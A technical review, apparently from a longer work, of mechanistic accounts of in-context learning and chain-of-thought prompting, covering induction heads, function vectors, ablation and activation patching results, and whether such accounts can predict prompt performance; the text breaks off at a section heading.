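# Mechanistic explanations of in-context learning and chain-of-thought prompting, and what they predict

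## Demonstrations, reasoning steps and what it means to predict their effect

In-context learning and chain-of-thought prompting are two ways of getting better answers from a language model without retraining it. In the usual form of in-context learning, the user puts a few solved examples into the prompt, and the model does better on a new case of the same kind. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. Researchers have offered explanations of both effects, some very detailed. A harder test is whether researchers can use them to predict how well a prompt will perform before anyone runs it.

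Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced both the term "in-context learning" and GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They typically gave the model 10 to 100 solved examples per task, without changing its weights. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added reasoning steps to the examples. The largest GPT and PaLM models then wrote out their own reasoning on new problems, and their accuracy more than doubled on GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems.

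A demonstration is a solved example in a prompt, and the query is the new input at the end that the model has to answer. Direct answering means giving the answer without writing any steps first.

### How a transformer produces text

Most language models today are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (12,288 of them in the largest GPT-3). The vector then passes through a stack of layers (96 in that model), and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and each token position has its own.

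The additions come from two sorts of component. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, mixes information from them in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the residual stream. Feed-forward layers, also known as MLPs, work on one position at a time: they transform the vector there and add the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, write the outcome as a plain sum. In slightly simplified notation, after $L$ layers the residual stream is

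$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector, $a_\ell$ is what the attention heads of layer $\ell$ add and $m_\ell$ is what its feed-forward layer adds. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Because everything arrives by addition, an experimenter can take out a single term, or swap it for another, and watch what happens to the output.

The next token depends on the residual stream at the last position. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. The model converts the vector at that position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The software then picks the most likely token or draws one at random in proportion to the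 probabilities. Each forward pass yields one token, which the software adds to the text before the next pass begins.

Demonstrations enter this loop as text that attention heads can draw on at every forward pass. A chain of thought is also text, but the model writes it, using one forward pass per token. When the model produces its final answer, the heads can attend to the demonstrations, the query and the chain. Explaining how a model gets from demonstrations to a direct answer therefore involves a shorter input and far fewer passes than explaining how the same model reasons.

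### One task, four prompts

This word problem can serve as the query: "Each box holds 4 pens. Ana has 3 boxes and gives away 5 pens. How many pens are left?" A user can give it to a model in four ways, depending on whether the prompt has a demonstration and whether it calls for reasoning.

| | Direct answering | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | The query, then "The answer is" | The query, then "Let's think step by step." |
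| One demonstration | "Each bag holds 6 apples. Ben has 2 bags and eats 3 apples. How many apples are left? The answer is 9." Then the query. | "Each bag holds 6 apples. Ben has 2 bags and eats 3 apples. How many apples are left? 2 bags of 6 make 12 apples. 12 − 3 = 9. The answer is 9." Then the query. |

The prompt at the bottom right is a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt, the kind Wei and colleagues used. The one at the top right is a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method and found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" was enough to make a large model reason without demonstrations.

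With accuracies for all four prompts, one can ask whether demonstrations and reasoning help independently of each other. The interaction measures how far they do not:

$$\text{interaction} = A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{demonstrations}} - A_{\text{reasoning}} + A_{\text{neither}}$$

Suppose a model scores 20 per cent with neither demonstrations nor reasoning, 35 with demonstrations only, 60 with reasoning only and 62 with both. Demonstrations alone add 15 points and reasoning alone adds 40, so the combined prompt would score 75 if the two gains added up. It scores 62, so the interaction is 62 − 35 − 60 + 20 = −13 points. Demonstrations add 15 points when the model answers directly but only 2 when it reasons. A positive interaction would mean that demonstrations and reasoning each make the other more useful.

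Kojima and colleagues measured accuracy for all four prompts on GSM8K and on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, using text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time. Both prompts with demonstrations used the same eight example problems, but only one included written reasoning. They also repeated the two prompts without demonstrations using a different phrase to draw out the final answer. The last column of the table applies the formula above to their accuracies.

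| Accuracy, per cent | Neither | Demonstrations | Reasoning | Both | Interaction, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7 | 33.8 | 78.7 | 93.0 | −1.8 |
| MultiArith, other answer phrase | 22.7 | 33.8 | 79.3 | 93.0 | +2.6 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 | 15.6 | 40.7 | 48.7 | +2.8 |
| GSM8K, other answer phrase | 12.5 | 15.6 | 40.5 | 48.7 | +5.1 |

For this model the two gains are nearly additive. It would be a mistake to read much into the signs of the interactions, though, because rewording the request for the answer turns the MultiArith interaction from negative to positive. Each figure for a prompt with demonstrations also comes from a single run, and when Kojima and colleagues swapped one set of four worked demonstrations for another, MultiArith accuracy moved from 89.2 to 90.5 per cent.

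The sign of an interaction can also depend on the scale. A model that already gets 78.7 per cent right can gain at most 21.3 percentage points, which limits how large any further improvement can look. Statisticians often use log-odds instead (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones), which have no such ceiling. On that scale, the interactions for the original wording are about +0.42 for MultiArith and −0.14 for GSM8K, the reverse of the signs in the table. Anyone who forecasts an interaction therefore has to specify the scale and the exact wording beforehand.

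The scoring rule belongs on that list too. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that common evaluation software for GSM8K takes the last number in the output as the answer, while models that reason without demonstrations often put the answer inside a box marker. The software misjudged many of those answers, so demonstrations seemed to help because they showed the expected format. After the scoring was corrected, demonstrations gave no substantial gain for recent models such as Qwen2.5, though older ones such as LLaMA2-7B still improved. All of the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the results fill only the right-hand column of the four-prompt table, and the interaction can't be calculated from them.

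### Three things that go by the name of mechanism

People use the phrase "mechanistic explanation" for at least three kinds of account, and they call for different evidence.

Some accounts attribute a behaviour to particular attention heads or feed-forward layers. Examples include induction heads, which promote whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current pattern, and heads that carry a function vector, a compact code for the task. A small set of such components, together with the connections between them, is called a circuit. These accounts predict that removing the named components will shrink the effect.

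Other accounts describe an algorithm, the procedure that leads from the demonstrations to the answer, and may leave open which parts of the network carry it out. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, review studies in which transformers approximate gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Gradient descent adjusts a rule in small steps that each reduce its error. Such an account can be very exact, since it specifies the number the model should output for a given list of examples. It can also be hard to settle which algorithm transformers use. Anwar and colleagues report disagreement even for linear regression, one of the simplest learning tasks, with some studies pointing to gradient descent and others to a higher-order procedure such as Newton's method.

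A third approach starts from the statistics of the training data. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) note that documents stay coherent over long stretches, so a model has to infer what a document is about to predict the next word well. They argue that the model infers the hidden concept shared by a prompt's demonstrations in much the same way. When they trained networks on a small artificial dataset with this long-range coherence, in-context learning appeared in both transformers and LSTMs, an older design. This counts against the view that in-context learning needs a transformer's attention heads. Like large models, the trained networks were sensitive to the order of the examples and sometimes did better with no examples than with several.

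All three accounts could be true of one model, because training data can favour an algorithm and particular heads can carry it out. But evidence for one account does little to support the others. For example, finding a head whose removal stops in-context learning doesn't show which algorithm the model uses. The word "mechanistic" is also used loosely. Barez and colleagues reserve it for work that examines a model's internal computations, which would exclude an account based only on training data.

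### Ablation and activation patching

Most evidence about components comes from two kinds of experiment. One is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zeros or with its average output over many inputs. If the model then fails at the task, the component mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. They also warn about backup heads, which contribute little until an experimenter disables another head, and then make up for part of the loss. In one study they made up for about 70 per cent of it. This makes an important head look less important than it is, though its effect usually remains visible.

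Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda's example is the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves an internal activation, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites the same activation with the saved one. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. Everything the two prompts share, such as the language and the type of question, stays constant. Copying an activation from a prompt on which the behaviour works into a corrupted prompt tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree, because restoring one component has no effect when the behaviour needs two at once, and breaking one has no effect when either is enough.

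These experiments do test causes, but their results are narrow in scope. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result is evidence only about the kind of prompts used in the experiment. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which tested models of up to 6 billion weights, found that different choices of corruption method and metric could lead to different conclusions about the same model. Barez and colleagues add that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour, and that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one specific token. Such methods suit a one-word direct answer much better than a chain of thought, which may run to hundreds of tokens, with an early one able to change everything after it.

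### Explaining a result and predicting one

Being able to explain an interaction after seeing it is different from predicting it. One could explain the invented interaction of −13 points by saying that the model's own reasoning already supplies most of the information the demonstrations would have added. If the combined prompt had scored 88 per cent instead, the interaction would have been +13 points, and one could explain that by saying that worked demonstrations give the model examples of which steps to write.

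To test a mechanistic explanation, a forecaster specifies the model, prompt, scoring rule and expected result before running a prompt that was not used to build the explanation. The forecast also needs a baseline, and an obvious one, which involves no mechanism, is to add the separate gains from demonstrations and reasoning steps. Applied to the original-wording figures of Kojima and colleagues, this rule predicts 94.8 per cent for the combined prompt on MultiArith, where the actual figure was 93.0, and 45.9 per cent on GSM8K, where it was 48.7. A mechanistic account that did no better would deserve little trust as a forecasting tool, however well it described the attention heads. It could still beat the baseline by predicting which individual queries the model will get wrong. Anwar and colleagues note that benchmarks mostly report averages and so reveal little about single cases.

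Anwar and colleagues want forecasts for the sake of safety. They list 18 foundational problems for the safety of language models, the first being that in-context learning is a black box. Developers test a model before release, but users write prompts that the developers never tried, and those prompts can change what the model does without changing its weights. Anwar and colleagues argue that it is difficult to predict how in-context learning will alter a model's behaviour in deployment without knowing how it works. A prompt might bring out a dangerous new capability or get round a safeguard. They treat the mechanisms of reasoning as a separate problem and leave open how different styles of prompt affect in-context learning.

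Work published in 2026 suggests that the problem remains unsolved. According to *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026), existing theories of in-context learning assume one fixed prompt format and so do not describe what happens when the format changes. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) derives error bounds for three of the four prompts in the table above. It omits reasoning without demonstrations, which is needed to compute the interaction between demonstrations and reasoning. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) measured the effect of adding demonstrations in five models and found four qualitatively different patterns of response. Barez and colleagues consider mechanistic analysis most necessary where a safety guarantee must extend to untested inputs, and they find a clear gap between current explanations and such guarantees.

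## How attention heads turn demonstrations into an answer

The most detailed explanations of in-context learning cover cases where the model answers directly, often in a single token. In these cases, attention heads have to carry any information from the demonstrations to the last position of the prompt. The first heads that researchers connected with in-context learning simply continue a pattern that has occurred before.

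### Induction heads

Take the text "red cup blue hat red", and suppose each word is one token. If the pattern repeats, the next word is "cup". A transformer can produce it with two attention heads in different layers:

1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer attends to the position just before and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The vector at "cup" now holds two facts: this token is "cup", and the token before it was "red".
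2. At the final "red", a head in a later layer attends to positions whose previous token was "red". Only "cup" qualifies.
3. The later head copies the identity of "cup" to the final position, which raises the score of "cup" as the next token.

The later head is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's score. Random tokens make a good test because the model can't have memorised which of them go together.

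The procedure needs two layers. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that "cup" and the second "red" have no information in common until the earlier head has written to the position of "cup". They trained a two-layer transformer, with one head per layer and no feed-forward layers, to look up labels in a list of items and labels, and could identify the procedure in the trained weights. They then simplified the model until 19 numbers described everything it could learn. Only three of these grew large in training: one makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the query attend to the right label, and one outputs that label. Training only those three hardly changed the learning curve. This explanation is about as complete as mechanistic explanations get, but the model is tiny and does only one task.

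Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large transformers, by matching similar tokens as well as identical ones. Their evidence came from 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Induction heads formed early in training, at the same time as a sudden improvement in in-context learning. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads could form at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. In small models, ablating the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

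The evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is stronger for small models than for large ones. The paper rates it as strong and causal for small models with only attention layers. For small models that also have feed-forward layers, it reports strong causal evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but weaker causal evidence that they account for most of it. For large models, the evidence that they account for most of it is correlational, and the paper warns that something else could explain the correlation.

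They also measured in-context learning differently from usual, by comparing the model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) at the 500th token of ordinary text with its loss at the 50th. A model that uses context well predicts later tokens better, but it doesn't necessarily get better at a task when it sees ten solved examples.

### Labels as entries in a lookup table

An induction head that matches exact tokens can't classify a new sentence. Suppose the demonstrations include "Burnt fish again -> bar" and "Such a lovely garden -> foo", and the query is "My train never came ->". The right answer is "bar", the label for complaints, but the query shares no words with the complaint about the fish.

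Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, worked out how three models of 3 to 4 billion weights handle prompts like this. In their account, each label token becomes an entry in a lookup table. The key is the class of the preceding sentence, here a complaint, and the value is the label itself, "bar". About twenty heads in the middle layers, the writers, attend from the label token back to its sentence and write the class into the label token's residual stream. About ninety heads in the upper layers, the readers, are in effect induction heads that match on the class of a sentence. At the arrow after the query, they match the query's class against the keys and copy the labels that fit.

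Attention heads compute a key and a value at every position; the keys determine where a head attends, and the values determine what it copies. Gao and Gao patched the two separately and scored each prompt by its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 2 nats means that the model rates the right label about seven times as probable as the wrong one. In Qwen3-4B, exchanging "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt reversed the answer, and the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 carried 86 per cent of that effect. Replacing one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class, with the labels unchanged, lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, and the keys in those layers accounted for 2.35 nats of that drop. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats.

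Removing any twenty heads from the upper layers might damage a model, so the ablations compared removing twenty readers with removing twenty random heads from the same layers, using prompts that had played no part in choosing the readers. Removing the readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, roughly the whole margin of an intact model on these prompts (0.68), while removing the random heads raised it by 0.02. Yet removing any single reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats, so a researcher who ablated heads one at a time could easily conclude that none of them mattered. No head contributed more than 0.2 nats to the answer directly, so a strong preference has to be a sum over many heads.

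Gao and Gao found 24 heads that work in the opposite direction. These "brakes" lower the score of the most recent label. Removing them raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for removing random heads, but also biased the model towards the last label in the prompt.

### What switches reading on and off

A head's attention weights always add up to one, so a reader has to attend to something even when the prompt contains nothing worth copying. In these models, the spare attention goes to the first position, called an attention sink. The readers shift their attention away from the sink when a label has occurred more than once in the prompt. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect repeated labels, and later heads combine this information into a single direction in the residual stream at the arrow. Gao and Gao call this signal the gate.

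The model gave the right label about 20 per cent of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80 per cent with two, and 96 per cent with six. A label that appears only once is still usable if other labels in the prompt repeat. In prompts where no label repeated, one of the sharpest reader heads put 91 per cent of its attention on the attention sink. When the researchers added the gate direction by hand, that figure dropped to 37 per cent.

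The evidence for the gate is weaker than the evidence for the readers. In Qwen, only a quarter to a third of the gate's effect on the answer passed through the readers' queries, the route the account describes, and the rest went through unidentified components. In the other two models, removing the repeat detectors weakened the gate signal as expected, but the answers did not change as the account predicts. Still, there is a plausible reason for a gate to exist. When Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch, a gate appeared only when the training data made it a mistake to trust labels that never repeat.

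### A forecast that half worked

Gao and Gao also put their account in a form that makes numerical predictions. Let $N$ be the number of demonstrations and $n$ the number whose class matches the query. The share of a reader's attention that falls on the matching labels should be

$$m = \frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N - n) + c}$$

where $L$ is the head's preference for a matching label over a non-matching one, and $c$ stands for the pull of everything else in the prompt, including the sink. The formula itself follows from the way attention weights work. The empirical claim is that $L$ and $c$ stay the same for a given head when the prompt changes.

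They fitted the constants on prompts with twelve demonstrations and then predicted attention on prompts with only one demonstration per class. The median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama, on a scale from 0 to 1. For prompts with eighteen demonstrations, they decided beforehand to count a median error below 0.07 as success. The errors were 0.15 and 0.13, and the formula overestimated the attention for more than nine heads in ten. Each head gives a nearly fixed total amount of attention to matching labels, so extra demonstrations split that total among more labels. One head put 18 per cent of its attention on matching labels when there were six and 19 per cent when there were nine.

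The failure is a warning about longer prompts, since the formula had fitted the twelve-demonstration data very well.

If the labels have a meaning of their own, such as "animal" and "food", the model can use that meaning as well as the demonstrations, and swapping the labels makes the two conflict. In Qwen3-4B, the margin was 5.40 nats with the natural labels and 0.35 with the swapped ones. Half the sum of the two, 2.9 nats, is the part that follows the demonstrations, and half the difference, 2.5 nats, is the part that follows the meaning. With swapped labels, the margin was about zero in a model with 0.6 billion weights and 1.05 nats in one with 8 billion, so the larger model followed the demonstrations even when they conflicted with the words' meaning.

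### An earlier three-step account

*Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2025) had already described a similar process in larger models, of up to 70 billion weights, using ordinary labels such as "positive". First, the model encodes the meaning of each text at the token just before its label, such as the colon in "Label:". Attention heads then merge this encoding into the label token. Finally, heads at the query's colon find label tokens whose merged encoding resembles the query's, and copy those labels.

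The two accounts agree on the main point, that label tokens hold both the label and a summary of the text before it, but they differ on how the summary gets there. Cho and colleagues trace it through the colon, while the heads that write the summary in Gao and Gao's account attend to the words of the sentence. The models and prompt formats also differ, so both accounts could be right. The three-step account has no gate or brakes, but it does explain two familiar weaknesses of in-context learning. The merging step does not distinguish correct labels from wrong ones, since heads copied the text into the label token just as strongly when the researchers replaced the label with a wrong one. The model also encodes two texts more similarly when they are close together in the prompt, which gives demonstrations near the query an advantage. Disabling the three steps seriously damaged performance,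 but Cho and colleagues also found other routes to the answer running in parallel.

### Function vectors

A lookup table only works if the answer is already in the prompt. Given "France -> Paris, Japan -> Tokyo, Peru ->", a model has to answer "Lima", which appears in none of the demonstrations. The demonstrations show the relation between country and capital, and the fact about Peru comes from the model's weights. In 2023 Todd and colleagues and, concurrently, Hendel and colleagues found that models carry the relation in a compact form, a function vector. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use Todd and colleagues' method to find the heads that produce it:

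1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and record each head's average output.
2. Shuffle the answers among the demonstrations, so that the prompts no longer show the task.
3. On a shuffled prompt, replace the output of one head with its average from the intact prompts. The head's score is the resulting gain in the model's prediction of the right answer.

The function vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. An experimenter adds it to the residual stream at the last position of a prompt without demonstrations, such as "Peru ->". If the model now answers "Lima", the vector has substituted for the demonstrations.

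An average over many prompts can't tell anyone what a particular demonstration contributes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, therefore extracted a separate vector from each prompt. They also blocked attention so that the last position could receive information from only one demonstration and the query, which gave them a vector for every single demonstration. They then tested whether the vector $v$ of the full prompt is a weighted sum of the single ones:

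$$v \approx w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_n v_n$$

In Gemma-2 2B, with three to ten demonstrations, the sum accounted for at least 87.5 per cent of the variance in the full vector on average. Inserting the sum into prompts without demonstrations also recovered most of the accuracy that the full vector gave. This second check matters because two vectors can point in nearly the same direction and still differ in the part that affects the answer.

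A toy example shows how the weights matter. Suppose two demonstrations teach the English past tense: "walk -> walked" and "cut -> cut". The second is ambiguous, since it also fits the rule "repeat the word". Let each vector have two coordinates, the first for the past tense and the second for repetition, and let the demonstrations contribute $v_1 = (4, 0)$ and $v_2 = (2, 2)$. With equal weights, the prompt's vector is

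$$0.5\,(4, 0) + 0.5\,(2, 2) = (3, 1)$$

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 it is

$$0.8\,(4, 0) + 0.2\,(2, 2) = (3.6, 0.4)$$

The past tense leads by 2 in one case and by 3.2 in the other, although the demonstrations are the same.

Wang and colleagues found that models shift attention towards clear demonstrations. In one experiment on the past tense, three of ten demonstrations were unambiguous, and in the intact model those three received 61 per cent of the attention that function-vector heads gave to demonstrations. When the researchers prevented the demonstrations from exchanging information, the share fell to 32 per cent, close to the 30 per cent of an even split. So the lower layers must somehow compare the demonstrations with each other before the function-vector heads collect the result. When every demonstration was clear, attention depended mostly on position and favoured the latest ones,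 and the exchange of information between demonstrations made it somewhat more even.

Gao and Gao's readers seem to work differently, selecting demonstrations that resemble the query. Wang and colleagues note that many theoretical models, including those based on gradient descent, also weight demonstrations by similarity to the query, whereas function-vector heads favour the ones that identify the task. The difference may come from the tasks. With made-up labels, only demonstrations of the query's class contain the right answer. When the task is to name a country's capital, every demonstration shows the same relation, so there is less reason to prefer one that resembles the query.

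The weighted sum describes only the function vector. Later layers turn that vector into an answer, and their output need not change in proportion to it. Doubling a demonstration's weight may leave the answer unchanged if it was already right, or change it if two candidates were nearly tied.

### Which heads matter

By 2023, researchers had proposed induction heads and function-vector heads as rival explanations of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt compared them in twelve models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. For each model, they listed the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function-vector score. The two lists had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. The scores were still correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for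 induction score.

Because of that correlation, removing the top induction heads also removes heads that carry part of the function vector, and a researcher may wrongly attribute the damage to the loss of induction. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations, sparing the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and the top 2 per cent of induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. They removed between 1 and 20 per cent of all heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads now did about as little harm as removing random ones, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large loss. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

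They also repeated the ablations with the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than 345 million weights, the ranking was reversed, and removing induction heads had the larger effect, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Much of the dispute was therefore about two different quantities, both called in-context learning. Induction heads help a model predict later tokens in ordinary text, while function-vector heads help it perform tasks demonstrated in the prompt. During training, many heads began as induction heads and later became function-vector heads, but none changed in the opposite direction.

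### Recognising a task and learning it

Accuracy alone may not show which ability an ablation has damaged. A model that classifies reviews has to restrict its answer to the labels in use, say "positive" and "negative" (task recognition), and pick the right one (task learning). Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for heads that specialise in one or the other. Recognition heads raise the scores of the labels as a group, while learning heads raise the score of the right label relative to the wrong ones.

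The researchers ablated the top 3 per cent of recognition heads and, separately, of learning heads in Llama 3 8B, using eight demonstrations per prompt and averaging over seven datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 20, and accuracy collapsed too. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10 per cent while accuracy dropped by about 30 per cent, because the model still answered with labels but more often chose the wrong one. In a further test that supports the distinction, the researchers scrambled the letters in the demonstration texts so that there was no mapping to learn. Removing the learning heads then made hardly any difference, while removing the recognition heads was as harmful as before.

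Induction heads overlapped more with recognition heads than with learning heads. The top 10 per cent of induction heads corresponded to roughly the top 20 per cent for recognition, but only to the top 50 per cent for learning. Removing them greatly reduced performance, which seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the overlap, since removing the top induction heads also removes many important recognition heads. Yin and Steinhardt's restricted ablations were designed to avoid this confound.

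Which heads' outputs are worth inserting also depends on the task. For classification, adding the outputs of recognition heads to prompts without demonstrations brought accuracy close to the level reached with demonstrations. The outputs of learning heads worked better for writing a short film review with a given sentiment, where there was no fixed list of labels to recognise.

### Growing induction heads on purpose

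If induction heads drive in-context learning, training that produces more of them should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights. During training they mixed in short snippets in which a string of random tokens appears twice, the pattern that induction heads complete. Every model of a given size was trained with the same amount of computation, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

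At the two smaller model sizes, the best snippet mix made induction behaviour appear in earlier layers and in slightly more heads, but performance with demonstrations did not consistently improve. The researchers then ablated either the strongest induction heads in each layer or an equal number of random heads, and measured the change in accuracy on simple tasks such as capitalising a word or naming the next item in a series.

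| Change in accuracy, per cent | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With snippets: induction heads removed | With snippets: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion weights | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| 0.5 billion weights | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 1 billion weights | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

The models that had seen only natural text depended more on their induction heads. Sabry and Belz conclude that a mechanism can be detectable in a model without the model's performance depending on it, possibly because the snippets produced redundant heads that can replace one another.

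The conclusion is sensible, but its support comes mainly from the two smaller sizes. At 1 billion weights, the model without snippets had the earlier and stronger induction heads and also the best results on the simple tasks, so at that size the visible behaviour did match performance. The figures are also noisy, as removing random heads from the smallest model raised its accuracy by 17 per cent. Because the only comparison was with removing random heads, some of the losses may be due to induction heads that also act as function-vector heads.

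### Adding one to a sum

Most of these experiments use one-step tasks, such as naming a capital. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) uses a two-step task, in which the model has to add two numbers and then add 1 to the sum. The demonstrations have the form "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", so the right answer to "3+3=" is 7. All six models tested could do this to some extent, and all improved with more demonstrations.

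Ye and colleagues traced the extra step in Gemma-2 9B to a circuit shaped like an induction head. When the model reaches the equals sign in the demonstration "1+1=", it has already prepared the answer 2, but the next token is 3. Heads at that token attend back to the equals sign, and Ye and colleagues hypothesize that these heads register the discrepancy. At the query's equals sign, a group of later heads attends to the demonstrations' answers and writes "+1" into the residual stream. Ye and colleagues call these later heads function induction heads because they carry over an operation instead of a token, which is what an ordinary induction head carries over.

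Replacing the outputs of six of these heads with the outputs those heads produce on ordinary sums cut accuracy on off-by-one addition, with sixteen demonstrations, from 86 per cent to 0. The model now gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had minimal effect. So the model could still compute the ordinary sum, and the six heads supplied only the extra step of adding one. Each of them supplied part of that step. For an ordinary sum of $x$, one head mainly raised the score of $x+1$, and another raised the scores of all digits greater than $x$. Some weaker heads outside the six helped by lowering the scores of $x$ and $x-1$.

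In Llama 2 7B, Ye and colleagues found the heads responsible for the extra step in layers 29 to 31, while Todd and colleagues had found function-vector heads only before layer 20. Someone who used the published list of function-vector heads to predict which removals would abolish the extra step would therefore have chosen the wrong heads.

The same six heads take part in base-8 addition, where the account helps explain the model's mistakes. The sum 25+16 is 41 in ordinary arithmetic and 43 in base 8. The model seems to work out the ordinary sum and then sometimes add 2. It left the ordinary sum unchanged in 83 per cent of the cases that needed this correction to the last digit alone, and changed the sum in 7 per cent of the cases where it was already right. The model had learned the correction from the demonstrations but not when to use it, which an overall accuracy figure would not show.

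### What to expect from a new prompt

If a prompt contains ten clear demonstrations of a simple word task, the later ones should have somewhat more influence on the answer. If most of the ten are ambiguous, the few that identify the task should have most of the influence, wherever they appear. For classification with made-up labels, at least one label has to occur twice before the model can be expected to use any of them, and going from twelve demonstrations to eighteen should only slightly increase the attention to matching labels.

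Gao and Gao tried to teach models to sort words by properties such as their third letter. No number of demonstrations helped when the model had no simple internal representation of the property at the arrow. Writing the missing key into the label tokens and the query by hand raised accuracy from 50 to 71 per cent. To predict whether demonstrations will help, they suggest testing for the property with a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) before writing the prompt. So far, what a probe finds has only been shown to correlate with what a model can learn from demonstrations.

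Predictions about ablations need more care. Removing function-vector heads should hurt performance more than removing the same number of induction heads, at least for one-step tasks in models with over a billion weights. Removing recognition heads should produce answers outside the label set. This prediction should hold fairly well on new datasets, because Yang and colleagues found much the same recognition heads across their seven datasets, while the learning heads varied. Removing a single reader should do almost nothing. For a task with an extra step, researchers would have to locate the heads again.

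All of these forecasts concern a single answer produced in one forward pass, and even then they leave out a lot. If the prompt contains the demonstration about apples, whose answer is 9, followed by the question about Ana's pens, a circuit that only looked up labels would return 9. A function vector might convey that the task is arithmetic and the answer is a number, but other parts of the network would have to work out that 4 times 3 minus 5 is 7.

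If the model reasons before answering, it might write "3 boxes of 4 pens make 12" over about a dozen forward passes. The heads can weight the demonstrations differently at each pass, and the final answer can draw on the 12. Wang and colleagues studied only short mappings from one item to another and describe longer reasoning as an open challenge, and Gao and Gao exclude long-form tasks. An ablation that makes the direct answer wrong could leave the answer after a chain of thought correct, or it could disrupt the reasoning early on.

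## Small transformers whose answers a Bayesian model predicts

Researchers can sometimes predict a network's answers without examining its attention heads. If they generate all of its training data themselves, they can calculate the optimal Bayesian answer to any prompt and compare the network's output with it.

The idea goes back to Xie and colleagues' proposal that a model infers the hidden concept, such as a task, behind its prompt. The probability of an answer is then an average over concepts $c$:

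$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c p(\text{answer} \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

By Bayes' rule, the weight $p(c \mid \text{prompt})$ is proportional to the prior (how probable the concept was before the prompt) times the likelihood (how well the concept predicts the prompt). Each demonstration multiplies the likelihood by another factor, so a concept that fits the demonstrations soon outweighs the others.

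Calculating anything with this formula requires a list of the concepts and their priors. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) supplied these for small transformers in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, and needed two different priors to describe what the networks do.

### Two ways to predict the next ball

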